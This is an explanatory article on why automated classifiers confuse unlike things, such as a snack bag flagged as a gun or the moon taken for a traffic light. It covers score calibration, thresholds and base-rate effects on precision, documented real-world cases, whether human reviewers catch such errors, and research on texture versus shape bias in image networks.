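# When automated classifiers confuse unlike things, and whether human reviewers catch the errors

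## How an automated classifier decides, and how its errors are counted

An automated classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, a comment or a stretch of sensor readings, to one of a set of categories. A detector is a classifier that searches an image or a signal for one kind of thing and marks where it is. Schools run detectors on security camera footage to look for guns, cars use them to find pedestrians, and websites use classifiers to identify spam and abuse. Some of these programs' errors are ones a person might make, but others confuse things that no person would, such as a snack bag and a gun. The usual remedy for this second kind of error is to have a person check the program's output. How well this works depends on the person, on how the classifier produces alerts, and on how many of those alerts are wrong.

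### From an image to a score

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers that give the brightness and colour of each point. A modern classifier passes these numbers through a neural network, a long series of simple calculations whose settings come from training. The network reduces the grid to a shorter list of numbers, called features, which respond to things like edges, textures and shapes. A last step combines the features into one raw number for each category. Training adjusts the settings over many labelled examples until the right category tends to get the highest number, so the features are whatever helped with those examples, and nobody writes them by hand.

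These raw numbers can be of any size. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual way of turning them into scores, a formula called softmax. If z_k is the raw number for category k, then

$$\text{score}_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A classifier with three categories, rifle, umbrella and phone, might produce the raw numbers 4, 1 and 0 for an image. The scores are then 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, which add up to one apart from rounding. Raw numbers of −6, −9 and −10 produce exactly the same scores, because the scores depend only on the differences between the raw numbers. An image that matches "rifle" badly, and the other two categories even worse, can therefore score as high as a clear picture of a rifle.

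The classifier has to pick from the categories it has, whatever the image shows. For *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on ten kinds of plankton from the Baltic Sea, and it labelled 97% of new images of those ten kinds correctly. They then tested it on images of other things. It gave a score of 0.90 or more for some kind of plankton to 57% of the bubbles and fibres, and to 24% of the organisms that were missing from its training. It labelled many of the fibres as copepods, which are small crustaceans. In a second dataset, from a Swiss lake, the two shares were about equal (38% and 39%). Non-living things therefore don't always score higher than unfamiliar organisms, but many of them received high scores in both datasets.

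Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) explain in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* that the formula causes this because it ranks the available labels against each other, so a label can rank first without being a good match. Better features did not fix the problem in their tests on aircraft photographs. A stronger network raised the share of familiar aircraft that the system accepted and named correctly from 10% to 50%. But among unfamiliar aircraft with scores of at least 0.9, the share that the system accepted as familiar also rose, from 48% to 87%.

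A detector that detects only guns can leave an image unmarked. It has no category for a snack bag, so it either marks the bag as a gun or treats it as background.

### When a score is a probability

Software often shows users the score as a percentage of "confidence", and most people will read 90% as nine chances in ten of being right. That reading is correct only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that its scores match how often it is right. Guo and colleagues write that of 100 predictions with a score of 0.8, 80 should be correct. The image networks of 2017 were often poorly calibrated. A 110-layer network had an average score well above its accuracy, while a small network of 1990s design had an average score close to its accuracy. This is partly because a network that already gets nearly all its training examples right can still improve on the training measure by pushing its scores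 higher.

The fix they recommended, temperature scaling, divides all the raw numbers by the same constant before the softmax step. With a constant of 2, the rifle score in the example above drops from 0.94 to 0.74. Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the scores, so "rifle" still comes first and the error remains.

Overconfidence is no longer the general pattern. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that newer image networks tend to give scores that are too low on familiar kinds of images. Temperature scaling cut the average gap between score and accuracy from 9.4 percentage points to 1.6 for one of these networks, but it made another network's calibration worse on heavily corrupted images. Asking a language model to state its own confidence is also unreliable. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant and Huang, 2026) tested this with 15 models, and several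 scored worse than a baseline of calibrated random guessing, despite reasonable accuracy.

### Thresholds, false alarms and misses

A score leads to an alert only when it reaches a threshold that somebody has chosen. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (Sandireddy, 2026) studies this step in detectors that analyze camera images. Such a detector draws boxes around suspicious areas, scores each box, and then combines the box scores into a single score for the image. The simplest rule uses the highest box score. Another rule multiplies together the chances that each box is wrong and subtracts the result from one, so several weak boxes can add up to a high score. Three boxes with scores of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 give the image a score of 0.3 under the first rule and 0.61 under the second, so with a threshold of 0.5, only the second rule raises an alarm.

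An alert when the thing is absent is a false alarm. No alert when the thing is present is a miss. Lowering the threshold buys fewer misses with more false alarms, as one of Sandireddy's detectors shows under the simple rule:

| Threshold | Share of fire and smoke images missed | Share of other images with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17.3% | 0.7% |
| 0.25 | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| Low enough to miss about 1% | 0.9% | 9.2% |

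Which row of this table is best depends on how bad a missed fire is compared with a wasted trip, and the program has no information about that. A threshold chosen for one detector also doesn't carry over to another. At 0.5, a second detector missed only 8.4%.

Changing the threshold cannot fix every error. The worst misses in this test, including a tiny fire on the horizon, scored 0.00 because the detector drew no box. The highest-scoring false alarms included a forest in fog and a warm wall lamp in a bedroom. Raising the threshold enough to exclude them would also exclude more than a sixth of the images with real fire or smoke. A threshold that works in clear weather also may not work in fog. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes this point about two earlier studies, which tuned road-scene detectors on familiar images and so could not guarantee any particular miss rate once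 conditions changed.

### Why most alerts about rare things are wrong

Suppose a detector checks one million video clips, and ten of them show a gun. The base rate, which is the share of all inputs that contain what the detector looks for, is ten in a million. The detector catches nine of the ten guns and raises a false alarm on one in every thousand of the other 999,990 clips, which adds about 1,000 false alarms to the nine correct alerts. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, here 9 out of about 1,009, or about 0.9%.

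If engineers cut the false-alarm rate tenfold, to one in 10,000, the detector raises about 100 false alarms among 109 alerts. Precision rises to 8.3%, so about eleven in twelve alerts are still wrong. For half of the alerts to be right, the detector could raise only nine false alarms in a million clips, or about one in 111,000.

*Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general formula. With p for the base rate, D for the share of real cases that the detector catches and F for its false-alarm rate,

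$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \cdot D}{p \cdot D + (1-p) \cdot F}$$

When p is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless F is tiny too. The same detector would have a precision of 47% in a place where a thousand clips in a million show a gun. Precision therefore depends on how common guns are in the clips as well as on the program, so a figure from a vendor's test set tells us little about the precision to expect in a school corridor.

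Accuracy, the share of all inputs that a program gets right, does not show the problem. The first detector gets 99.9% of the clips right, which is less than the 99.999% that a program would get right by never raising an alert.

*Provocative radio transients and base rate bias* (2012) describes the same mistake, with nearly the same numbers, in a search for extraterrestrial signals. An imagined astronomer hears that the system errs 0.1% of the time and wrongly concludes that a detection is 99.9% certain. Stefan Axelsson made the argument in 2000 about programs that look for intruders on a computer network. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that machine-learning versions of these programs had only nominally better false-alarm rates.

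Omnilert, a company in Virginia, sells software that looks for guns in school camera footage. Alerts that reach a set threshold go to the company's monitoring staff, who can pass them on to the school. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports findings by Maryland's inspector general for education on the system's use in Baltimore County. Monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached schools over two years required a call to the police. Students suing over an October 2025 alert, when one of them had been eating Doritos, describe this as more than 99% false positives. This overstates the finding, since some alerts concerned replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. Still, with such a low base rate, one would expect very few alerts to require the police.

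According to the same lawsuit, the software put the probability of a firearm at 90%. Even if a detector is well calibrated in testing, a gun could still be very unlikely at that score. If a detector is perfectly calibrated on a test set in which half of the images show guns, then among test images with a score of 0.9, nine show a gun for every one that doesn't. In the million clips above, clips without a gun outnumber the others by 99,999 to one. If the detector responds to both kinds as it did in the test, the odds of a gun at that score are 9 to 99,999, or about one chance in 11,000.

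### Near and distant errors

In all of these counts, each false alarm adds one to the total, whether a toy gun or a clarinet triggered it. Yet most people would call the toy gun an understandable mistake and the clarinet an absurd one. A semantically distant error is a confusion between categories that people regard as unrelated in kind or use, such as mistaking a clarinet for a rifle. Mistaking a toy gun for a real one is a near error.

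Researchers usually measure the severity of a mistake by arranging the categories in a tree, as *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (2022) describes, and treating a mistake as more severe the further apart the two categories lie. In a driving example from *Addressing Mistake Severity in Neural Networks with Semantic Knowledge* (2022), a pedestrian is closer to a cyclist than to a branch, so a car that confuses a pedestrian with a cyclist is more likely to still respond sensibly than one that confuses a pedestrian with a branch.

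But the answer depends on the tree. A tree that sorts objects by use would put a toy gun with dolls and board games, far from firearms, even though toy makers often copy real guns. *Making Better Mistakes* (2019) concluded that the choice of relationships used to define "better" is crucial, and that there is a delicate balance between making mistakes milder and keeping accuracy high. The definition above therefore relies on what people regard as unrelated, not on any particular tree.

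Distance matters because it can affect whether the reviewer, the person who checks a machine's output and can accept or overrule it, catches the error. A good replica gun may fool the reviewer as well as the machine, but a clarinet should not if the picture on the reviewer's screen shows enough of it. Distance does not measure harm, since police may respond to a toy gun and a clarinet in the same way.

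### Where the person stands

People use "human in the loop" for very different arrangements. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose sorting them by what happens if the person does nothing.

Baum and Laux use "human in the loop" only for a person who must approve each output, whom they also call a gate. If this person does nothing, perhaps because they are distracted, the process stops. A person who watches and can step in is a switch, or a human "on the loop". If this person does nothing, the machine's output takes effect. The two roles can look almost the same on a screen. In one, the computer acts if the operator agrees, and in the other, it acts unless the operator objects within some seconds. Some machines act too fast for anyone to step in, and Baum and Laux give the example of a car's emergency braking.

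A person who hears appeals reviews a decision after it has taken effect, and usually only if somebody complains. An appeal can restore a deleted comment but cannot undo a police stop. The closest equivalent in Baum and Laux's scheme is periodic review, in which a person looks through past outputs and adjusts the system, for instance by moving the threshold. This changes later decisions but not the earlier ones.

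A person can hold one of these positions without doing the job. Someone who clicks "approve" every time is a gate in the causal sense, but *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) says that a gate that people pass as a matter of routine "supplies no oversight at all".

A person's place in the process also determines which errors they can catch. In the example of the million clips, an approver receives about 1,009 alerts and could in principle reject all 1,000 false ones, but never sees the tenth gun, because the classifier missed it and raised no alert. Appeals will not reveal it either, since they come from people harmed by an alert. Someone watching the camera feeds directly might spot it among the million clips. The approver may also overlook real guns that do trigger alerts, because only about one alert in 112 shows one and people tend to miss what they rarely find.

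## Recorded cases of things mistaken for unlike things

Automated classifiers have confused unlike things in school security, sports broadcasting, driving, police work and social media. Most known cases became public because somebody complained or posted a video, and the companies behind the programs have seldom explained what went wrong. The similarity that caused the error therefore usually has to be inferred from how the sensor works or what is visible in the picture.

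### Similar reflections

In December 2025 Hempfield Area High School in western Pennsylvania began testing Wi-AI, a system that uses Wi-Fi signals to search for hidden guns. Its maker, CurvePoint, grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University. According to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026), small devices near the entrances detect how bodies and belongings disturb radio waves. Software then looks for patterns associated with a weapon and can alert staff by text or email. Reese (2025) reports in *Hempfield Area joins Chartiers Valley in piloting AI weapon detector* that the district already had software that looks for guns in camera footage, but it can find only weapons in plain view. Radio waves can also detect a gun inside a bag.

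CurvePoint's chief executive, Skip Smith, told Reese that the system had reached 95% accuracy in laboratory tests, with a false-alarm rate of 4%. The hope was to reach 95% in the school too, which could have made Wi-AI its main security system. A high school can have 1,000 students coming through one or two entrances within 20 to 25 minutes, according to the superintendent of Chartiers Valley, another district that tested the system. If the laboratory rate of 4% applied to each student who walked in, there would be 40 false alarms every morning, or about one every 30 seconds.

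The sensor did worse in the school, where it had trouble telling weapons from binders, metal water bottles and battery packs. By November 2026 the school had switched it off without ever launching it full-time. "It's not near 95%, I could tell you that much," the superintendent, Mark Holtzman, told a local television station. Smith said Hempfield had been a test site, not an operational deployment, and blamed "environmental challenges". The district will get its money back. It still uses its older walk-through detectors, and WPXI's *Hempfield Area School District is adding weapons detection systems* (2026) put the cost of adding them at all five elementary schools at $121,000.

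Holtzman and Smith describe the purpose of the trial differently, but neither claims that the sensor is ready for use, so the failure is well documented. Neither gave a count of false alarms or a measured accuracy, so the size of the failure is unclear. The cause is also partly a guess. Metal reflects radio waves strongly, and guns, metal bottles, battery packs and the rings of many binders all contain it. That would explain the confusion, but "environmental challenges" could also refer to something else, such as walls or crowds that disturb the signal.

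Training had seemed to help at Chartiers Valley, where the superintendent told Reese about watching the model get better at telling a pen from a weapon or an umbrella. But the model's training evidently did not prepare it well enough for the other things in a Hempfield student's bag. At the end of September 2026, a behavioural health organization in Bradford, Pennsylvania, was still planning to install CurvePoint's technology, according to The Bradford Era's *Guidance Center to add firearm detection technology* (2026). That plan is now in doubt because Smith said in November that the company was not currently supporting operational deployments.

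Ordinary metal detectors have a similar weakness. Two Seattle high schools are preparing to try walk-through gates, and in October 2026 Letchner asked in *SPS Weapons Detector Pilot Questions* how the gates would work when laptops set them off. The question appeared on a personal website before the trial had started, so it is weak evidence about Seattle. The confusion is easier to understand than Hempfield's, because a simple metal detector responds to metal and laptops contain plenty of it.

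### Similar outlines and colours

In October 2020, when Covid rules kept fans out of the stadium, the Scottish football club Inverness Caledonian Thistle streamed a home match using an unmanned Pixellot camera that was meant to follow the light-coloured ball. According to the Inverness Courier's *Inverness Caley Thistle fans puzzled after unmanned camera followed linesman's head*, the camera kept turning to a linesman whose bald head was reflecting the sun. Gizmodo suggested that the head was just bright and round enough to be mistaken for a ball.

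Viewers missed some of the play, including the build-up to the visitors' goal. The match commentator confirmed the mistake and apologized to them, so there is little doubt that it happened. It is less clear how often. One fan complained of seeing the ball for only half the match, while the league admitted to "a few brief instances of wandering cameras". Neither gave a count, and the fan may have exaggerated or the league may have played the problem down. Someone complaining on the club's Facebook page suggested putting the camera on the other side of the pitch, out of the glare. If glare caused the mistake, the same program might have ignored the same linesman on a cloudy day.

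In July 2021, a Tesla owner named Jordan Nelson posted a video from a highway at dusk in which the car's display repeatedly marked the moon as a yellow traffic light. Business Insider's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon* (2021) notes that the moon was low and unusually yellow that evening. Its apparent size may also have contributed. The moon looks about half a degree wide, as does a 30-centimetre traffic lamp about 35 metres away. A single camera image contains no direct measurement of distance, though Business Insider argues that a self-driving system should account for the moon being hundreds of thousands of miles away.

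Nelson wrote that the car "wanted to keep slowing down". When somebody asked, he said it was only a slight hesitation, and SlashGear's *Tesla Autopilot System Thinks The Moon Is A Yellow Light* (2021) notes that the speed on the screen doesn't appear to change. His video and one from a second owner show the system mistaking the moon for a yellow light, but the evidence that his car slowed is mainly his own account. Tesla had not responded when SlashGear published. Business Insider wrote that a car that slows without warning on a highway can endanger the traffic around it, but that a car that sees too many traffic lights is arguably safer than one that sees too few.

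Other Tesla owners have reported that their cars mistook the sun for a red light and a roadside Burger King sign for a stop sign. In the second case the car began to slow down on a 40-mph road, then carried on. Tesla fixed that error with a software update. The same article reports two mistakes of a different kind. One car kept stopping for a stop sign pictured on a billboard, and another reacted to a truck that was carrying real traffic lights. In both cases the software identified the objects correctly but treated them as signals to the driver.

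London's Metropolitan Police used image recognition software to search seized phones and computers for pictures of drugs, guns and money, but found it unreliable for nudity. Gizmodo quotes Mark Stokes, the force's head of digital and electronics forensics, as saying that it sometimes mistook a desert for an indecent image. Many people have desert screensavers, he said, and the program "picks it up thinking it is skin colour". Colour alone seems to have been enough to cause the error. An examiner presumably has to spend time looking at each false alarm. This is the least documented of these cases. Stokes was in a position to know about the problem, but his comment gives no count, and his explanation was an impression, not the result of a test.

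The case of the onions is better documented, because Facebook admitted the error. In October 2020 a seed shop in Newfoundland tried to advertise Walla Walla onion seeds on Facebook, which rejected the advertisement as "overtly sexual". The BBC's *Why some onions were too sexy for Facebook* describes the photograph as showing onions piled in a wicker basket, with some slices on the side. The onions' round shape probably caused the error, perhaps together with their colour. Facebook apologized for the mistake, which it attributed to its automated technology. Global News reports that the company approved the advertisement after the shop's manager asked for a review.

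### Similar words

Text classifiers can confuse unlike subjects that share words, much as image classifiers can confuse objects that share outlines or colours. In June 2020 Antonio Radić, who runs a chess channel on YouTube with more than a million subscribers, was interviewing the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura live when the broadcast cut out. YouTube showed viewers a message saying it had removed the video for "harmful and dangerous" content. The video stayed offline for 24 hours. Wired's *Why a YouTube Chat About Chess Got Flagged for Hate Speech* (2021) reports that YouTube called the removal a mistake and declined to say anything else.

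Radić suspected that talk of black against white was to blame. Ashiqur KhudaBukhsh and Rupak Sarkar of Carnegie Mellon University tested whether this was plausible. They did not know what software YouTube used, so they trained two versions of a language model called BERT to recognize hate speech, one on messages from the racist website Stormfront and the other on Twitter posts. They ran both on 681,995 comments from 8,818 videos on five popular chess channels.

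The classifiers flagged only about 1% of the material. KhudaBukhsh and Sarkar read a random sample of 1,000 comments that at least one classifier had flagged. Technology Networks' *AI Could Confuse Chess Chat for Racist Rants* reports that 82% of the sampled comments contained no hate speech. The words "black", "white", "attack" and "threat" seemed to trigger the flags. KhudaBukhsh thought that the usual training data probably contained few examples of chess talk, so the classifiers had little chance to learn that these words can be harmless.

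The 82% is the share of flagged comments that were false alarms, so precision was only 18%. If the classifiers flagged 1% of the comments, they flagged about 6,800, of which about 5,600 were false alarms, and more than 99% of all the comments did not trigger a false alarm. As with guns in school corridors, precision was low partly because the base rate was low. On the same assumption, the flagged comments that really were hateful made up only about 0.2% of the total. The 82% doesn't measure how many hateful comments the classifiers missed, since it covers only flagged comments.

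Wired's own small test suggests that the trigger words are not the whole explanation. The magazine gave some of the chess comments to two other classifiers, one from Facebook and one from Jigsaw, a sister company of Google. A comment about the white king making a move that ends black's attack was rated 90% likely not to be hate speech. Another, containing the sentence "White is stomping all over black's defenses", was rated more than 60% likely to be hate speech. Both comments contain "white", "black" and "attack", so something else must explain the difference, perhaps the violent tone of the second. Two comments picked by a magazine are too little evidence to measure the effect.

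The study makes this explanation of what happened to Radić plausible but doesn't settle it. KhudaBukhsh and Sarkar found that classifiers of this general type do make the error, but they tested their own versions of BERT, and platforms like YouTube probably have more sophisticated programs. They concluded that relying on ready-made classifiers for chess discussions can be misleading without a human in the loop.

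### What collections of incidents leave out

Several organizations collect cases like these, but their summaries can be less accurate than their sources. The AI Incident Database, a public archive that groups news reports under numbered incidents, reprints the Wired article under a title that attributes the removal to a misunderstanding of chess language, although the article says that what happened "still isn't clear". The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a similar monitor. Its *YouTube AI Wrongly Flags Chess Content as Hate Speech, Blocks Popular Channel* (2021), a summary labeled as AI-generated, also presents this explanation as fact and adds that over 80% of chess-related comments could be misclassified. The study's figure was 82% of the roughly 1% of comments that the classifiers had flagged, or about 0.8% of all comments,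 so the summary overstates the problem about a hundredfold.

Even a carefully summarized collection of cases depends on which errors become known. Radić's case became known because of his large audience. "If a YouTuber isn't that famous, we will not see it," KhudaBukhsh told Wired. Funny errors also attract attention. Burger King offered a free Whopper to Tesla owners whose cars stopped at its signs, and newspapers readily reported the case of the bald linesman. Other errors become known because of the harm that follows. After the Doritos alert in Baltimore County, police arrived with guns drawn, according to the students' lawsuit that Matthews describes. A gun detector that reacts to a toy gun is less newsworthy, even if it does so every week. The large number of absurd cases in the news is therefore not evidence that absurd errors are more common than understandable ones.

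These cases establish that semantically distant errors happen outside the laboratory, with radio signals, images and probably text, and in the products of several unrelated companies. The recorded consequences range from viewers missing part of a football match to an armed police response. The cases can't be used to calculate an error rate. Pixellot said on its website at the time of the Inverness match that its cameras had covered more than 500,000 sporting events, according to Gizmodo, but nobody knows at how many of the others a camera followed the wrong thing without anyone complaining.

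Calculating a rate requires someone to review the alerts, including the dull ones. The Maryland inspector general's findings on the Baltimore County schools come closer to this, but they cover only what the software flagged, and most of what a detector processes never produces an alert. Matthews reports that more than 7,000 cameras are connected to the county's system. Nearly all of them should produce no alert nearly all of the time.

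Correct alerts occasionally make the news too. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) describes both the chip-bag alert and a detection system in another district that identified six real firearms. But those are an unusual kind of correct output, and six successes in one district and one failure in another are not a sound basis for estimating how often such systems are right.

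Misses are even harder to collect. Every case in this section involves a false alarm. Only the football camera also lost track of its target, and some 1,600 viewers could tell at once. If a student carries a gun past a sensor and never takes it out, there is no alert to complain about, and probably nobody knows that the sensor missed it.

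## Why things of different kinds can look alike to a classifier

People can group the same objects by appearance, material, use or kind. A toy gun looks like a real one but is a plaything, and a steel water bottle has the same use as a plastic one but is made of the same material as a gun. People switch between these groupings with little effort, and when they call a classifier's error absurd, they are usually judging it by use or kind.

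A classifier has only the signal from its sensor. A camera records light, and the Wi-Fi system at Hempfield recorded how objects disturbed radio waves. Neither signal contains an object's purpose. People supply that when they label the training examples, and the classifier can reproduce their labels only by finding patterns in the signal that tend to go with them. This often works because things made for the same purpose tend to look alike, but it fails when things made for different purposes look alike too.

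### What training rewards

Training rewards a classifier for giving the right label a high score, whichever features it uses to do so. The classifier can therefore learn shortcuts, which are features that predict the right label in the training data but are not what makes that label right. Shortcuts can come from an object's surroundings or from its surface.

A classifier can often identify what is in an image from very small pieces of it. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) describes a test of a network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels from images 224 pixels wide, and not how distant patches fit together. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the network included the right label in its top five guesses for 70% of new images, compared with 93% for an ordinary network of the same basic design.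 A network could therefore achieve most of the ordinary network's accuracy without learning what any whole object looks like.

*Making Better Mistakes* points out that the usual training penalty also ignores how categories are related. The penalty depends only on the score the network gives the right label. If a network gives a photograph of a rifle a score of 0.1 for "rifle", the penalty is the same whether the remaining 0.9 goes to "shotgun" or to "clarinet". Training with this penalty therefore doesn't directly teach the network that a rifle is more like a shotgun than like a clarinet.

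### Close together in the model's space

A network computes a list of features for each image, and these features work like coordinates. If there were only two features, each image would be a point on a sheet of paper. Real networks use hundreds or thousands of features, but images with similar features still lie close together.

Researchers often measure closeness by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers as seen from zero:

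$$\text{similarity}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

The top line multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two lists, each of which is the square root of the sum of the list's squared numbers. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. The similarity is 1 for lists that point in the same direction, 0 for lists at right angles, and −1 for lists that point in opposite directions.

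*Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) includes two photographs of cities with an image similarity of 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. One caption describes red double-decker buses in a British street, and the other describes an old building with a spire at night. In a language model, the captions had a similarity of only 0.44, an angle of about 64 degrees. Conversely, two photographs of small birds on branches had nearly identical captions, with a similarity of 0.97, but an image similarity of −0.06.

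Gaps this wide are uncommon, with the two similarities differing by more than 0.4 for about 2% of the pairs in the collection. Some difference is expected between any two models, but Gideoni and colleagues found that similarities from an image model and a language model typically differed about three times as much as those from two language models. The city photographs would not lead to a semantically distant error, since both show cities, but they demonstrate that closeness in an image model's space is different from closeness in what people would say about the pictures.

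*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) gives a clearer example of unlike things lying close together. A standard image network in the study placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because their textures, colours or backgrounds were similar. To find out how general this was, the researchers showed people three images at a time, asked which was the odd one out, and compared the networks' choices with the majority's. Random guessing would match the majority a third of the time.

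When the three images came from broadly different categories, the networks agreed with the majority in 36% to 57% of cases, while people agreed with one another in 62%. When two images shared a category and the third did not, agreement was 82% to 94% for networks trained to assign labels or to match images with captions, 70% for a network trained to write captions, and 89% for people. So a network can learn the boundaries between categories, which training rewards, without learning the larger groups those categories belong to. It can place a lizard close to a fruit and still label the lizard correctly, but if an unusual photograph causes an error, the wrong label may be a fruit rather than another reptile.

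A classifier is more likely to confuse things outside its training categories. If a gun detector was trained on few snack bags, it hasn't learned to separate them from guns, and it represents a bag using features that were useful for other objects. Gideoni and colleagues produced this type of error on purpose. They joined an image network to a language model. Both could already handle umbrellas, but the examples used to connect them included none. The combined system described a woman with an umbrella as holding "a colorful kite". Across all the concepts left out, it named the right one in 21.5% of test images, compared with 87.3% when the examples were complete.

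One paper argues that larger models will not remove the mismatch between images and language, because pictures and words carry different information. Its evidence that the mismatch causes everyday failures is weaker. Among 37 systems with different image networks, those with a better match did better on tests where such systems often fail, but the paper does not show that improving the match fixes the failures.

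Muttenthaler and colleagues tried to correct this. They adjusted one model to imitate people's odd-one-out choices, used it to generate many similar judgments, and trained other networks on those. The retrained networks represented lizards as more like other animals and less like fruit. Agreement on broadly different categories rose to between 66% and 69%, which can exceed the human figure because a majority verdict is more consistent than one person's. Accuracy on photographs chosen because networks tend to get them wrong rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large multimodal model from Google, did about as well as the better networks had before retraining, or slightly better, so training on a great deal of text had not supplied the missing structure by itself.

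### Texture or shape

According to the best-known explanation, from Geirhos and colleagues, classifiers confuse unlike things that have similar textures. The researchers used a program that repaints one image in the style of another to make 1,280 pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People and networks sorted the pictures into 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used network, did so 22.1% of the time, and three other networks between 17% and 43%.

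The network learned its preference for texture over shape from its training images. Researchers repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and trained a new ResNet-50 on the result. The share of answers that matched an object's shape rather than its texture rose to 81%.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) raise three objections to the conflict pictures. The "texture" often included pieces of shape, such as parts of chairs. It also filled the background, so it covered more of the picture than the object did. The people answered by clicking icons that showed outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape. The icons cannot explain the networks' answers, and seem unlikely to account for all of a gap of more than 50 points.

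Their own test weakens one cue at a time in ordinary photographs and measures how much accuracy remains. They disrupt overall shape by cutting the image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces. Using a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up local shape, meaning the form of parts such as a handle or an ear. A smoothing filter reduces texture, and conversion to grey removes colour. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained. CLIP is a network trained to match images with captions.

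| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer design | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Breaking up local shape reduced the basic ResNet-50's performance by far the most, while reducing texture had a much smaller effect. Better training of the same design closed more than half of the gap with people, and CLIP almost matched people. Some other networks still relied heavily on local shape despite modern training.

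The two designs disagree partly because they measure different things, and both results can be correct for the same network. The conflict pictures show which of two conflicting cues determines the network's answer, while the suppression test shows which cue the network needs. Suppose that in a photograph of a cat, texture adds 3 points to "cat", shape adds 2, and every other category has 1 point. If elephant skin replaces the fur, "elephant" beats "cat" by about 3 to 2, and the network looks biased towards texture. If a filter removes the fur's texture without replacing it, "cat" still wins by 2 to 1, and the network seems not to need texture.

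The strength of the suppression also matters. In their own measurements, Burgert and colleagues found that a smoothing filter with almost the same settings left about half of the texture in place, while shuffling a 6-by-6 grid left less than a fifth of the shape. A larger loss of accuracy after shuffling therefore does not prove that the network depends more on shape than on texture. Shuffling also adds edges that were not in the photograph, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

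*Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition* (Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues, 2025) supports the older view without using repainted pictures. Its method makes two versions of each image. One smooths away texture but keeps the main edges, and the other fills irregular cells with random pieces of the original. ResNet101, a larger relative of ResNet-50, classified 33% of the smoothed images and 85% of the jumbled ones correctly. ConvNeXt, a newer network, scored 84% and 97%. Across 43 networks, this method's measure of shape bias agreed closely with the one from conflict pictures.

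The dispute is partly about what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture filled with many bottles as a bottle texture, while Burgert and colleagues would say that it contains local shapes. Under either definition, older networks relied on small-scale detail far more than people do, and several newer ones rely on it less. This may explain errors like the snack bag, since a crease or a shiny edge might match part of a gun even though the whole outline does not. But the tests used research networks and photographs of everyday objects, so we cannot use them to determine what triggered any particular alert.

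The features a network relies on also vary with the kind of image. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same network on medical images, removing colour seriously reduced performance in most of the collections, and reducing texture did so in some. On satellite and aerial images, reducing texture hurt performance in every collection. This makes sense, since a ploughed field or a housing estate has no characteristic outline. Making a network rely more on shape, as people do, can also make it worse at some tasks. Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, compared a standard network with one modified in this way. The modified network was 3.1 percentage points better on sketches but 26.5 points worse at telling dog breeds apart.

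### How far off the errors are

Knowing which cues a network uses does not tell us how absurd its errors are. *Making Better Mistakes* used a tree of categories and measured the severity of an error by the height of the lowest group that contains both the right category and the wrong one. If breeds of dog sit at the bottom of the tree and "dog" is one step up, confusing two breeds has a severity of 1. Confusing a dog with a cat is more severe because the lowest group that contains both is higher up, perhaps "carnivore" or "mammal".

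Classifiers' error rates on ImageNet fell sharply in the years before that study, but the mix of mild and severe errors hardly changed. Errors were still, in the paper's words, "equally likely to be absurd or catastrophic when they do occur".

As with the toy gun, the result depends on the category tree. The same paper gives the example of a self-driving car, which could do far more harm by mistaking a person for a tree than by mistaking a lamppost for a tree. A category tree that first separates living things from manufactured ones would rank the lamppost error as worse, because people and trees are both alive.

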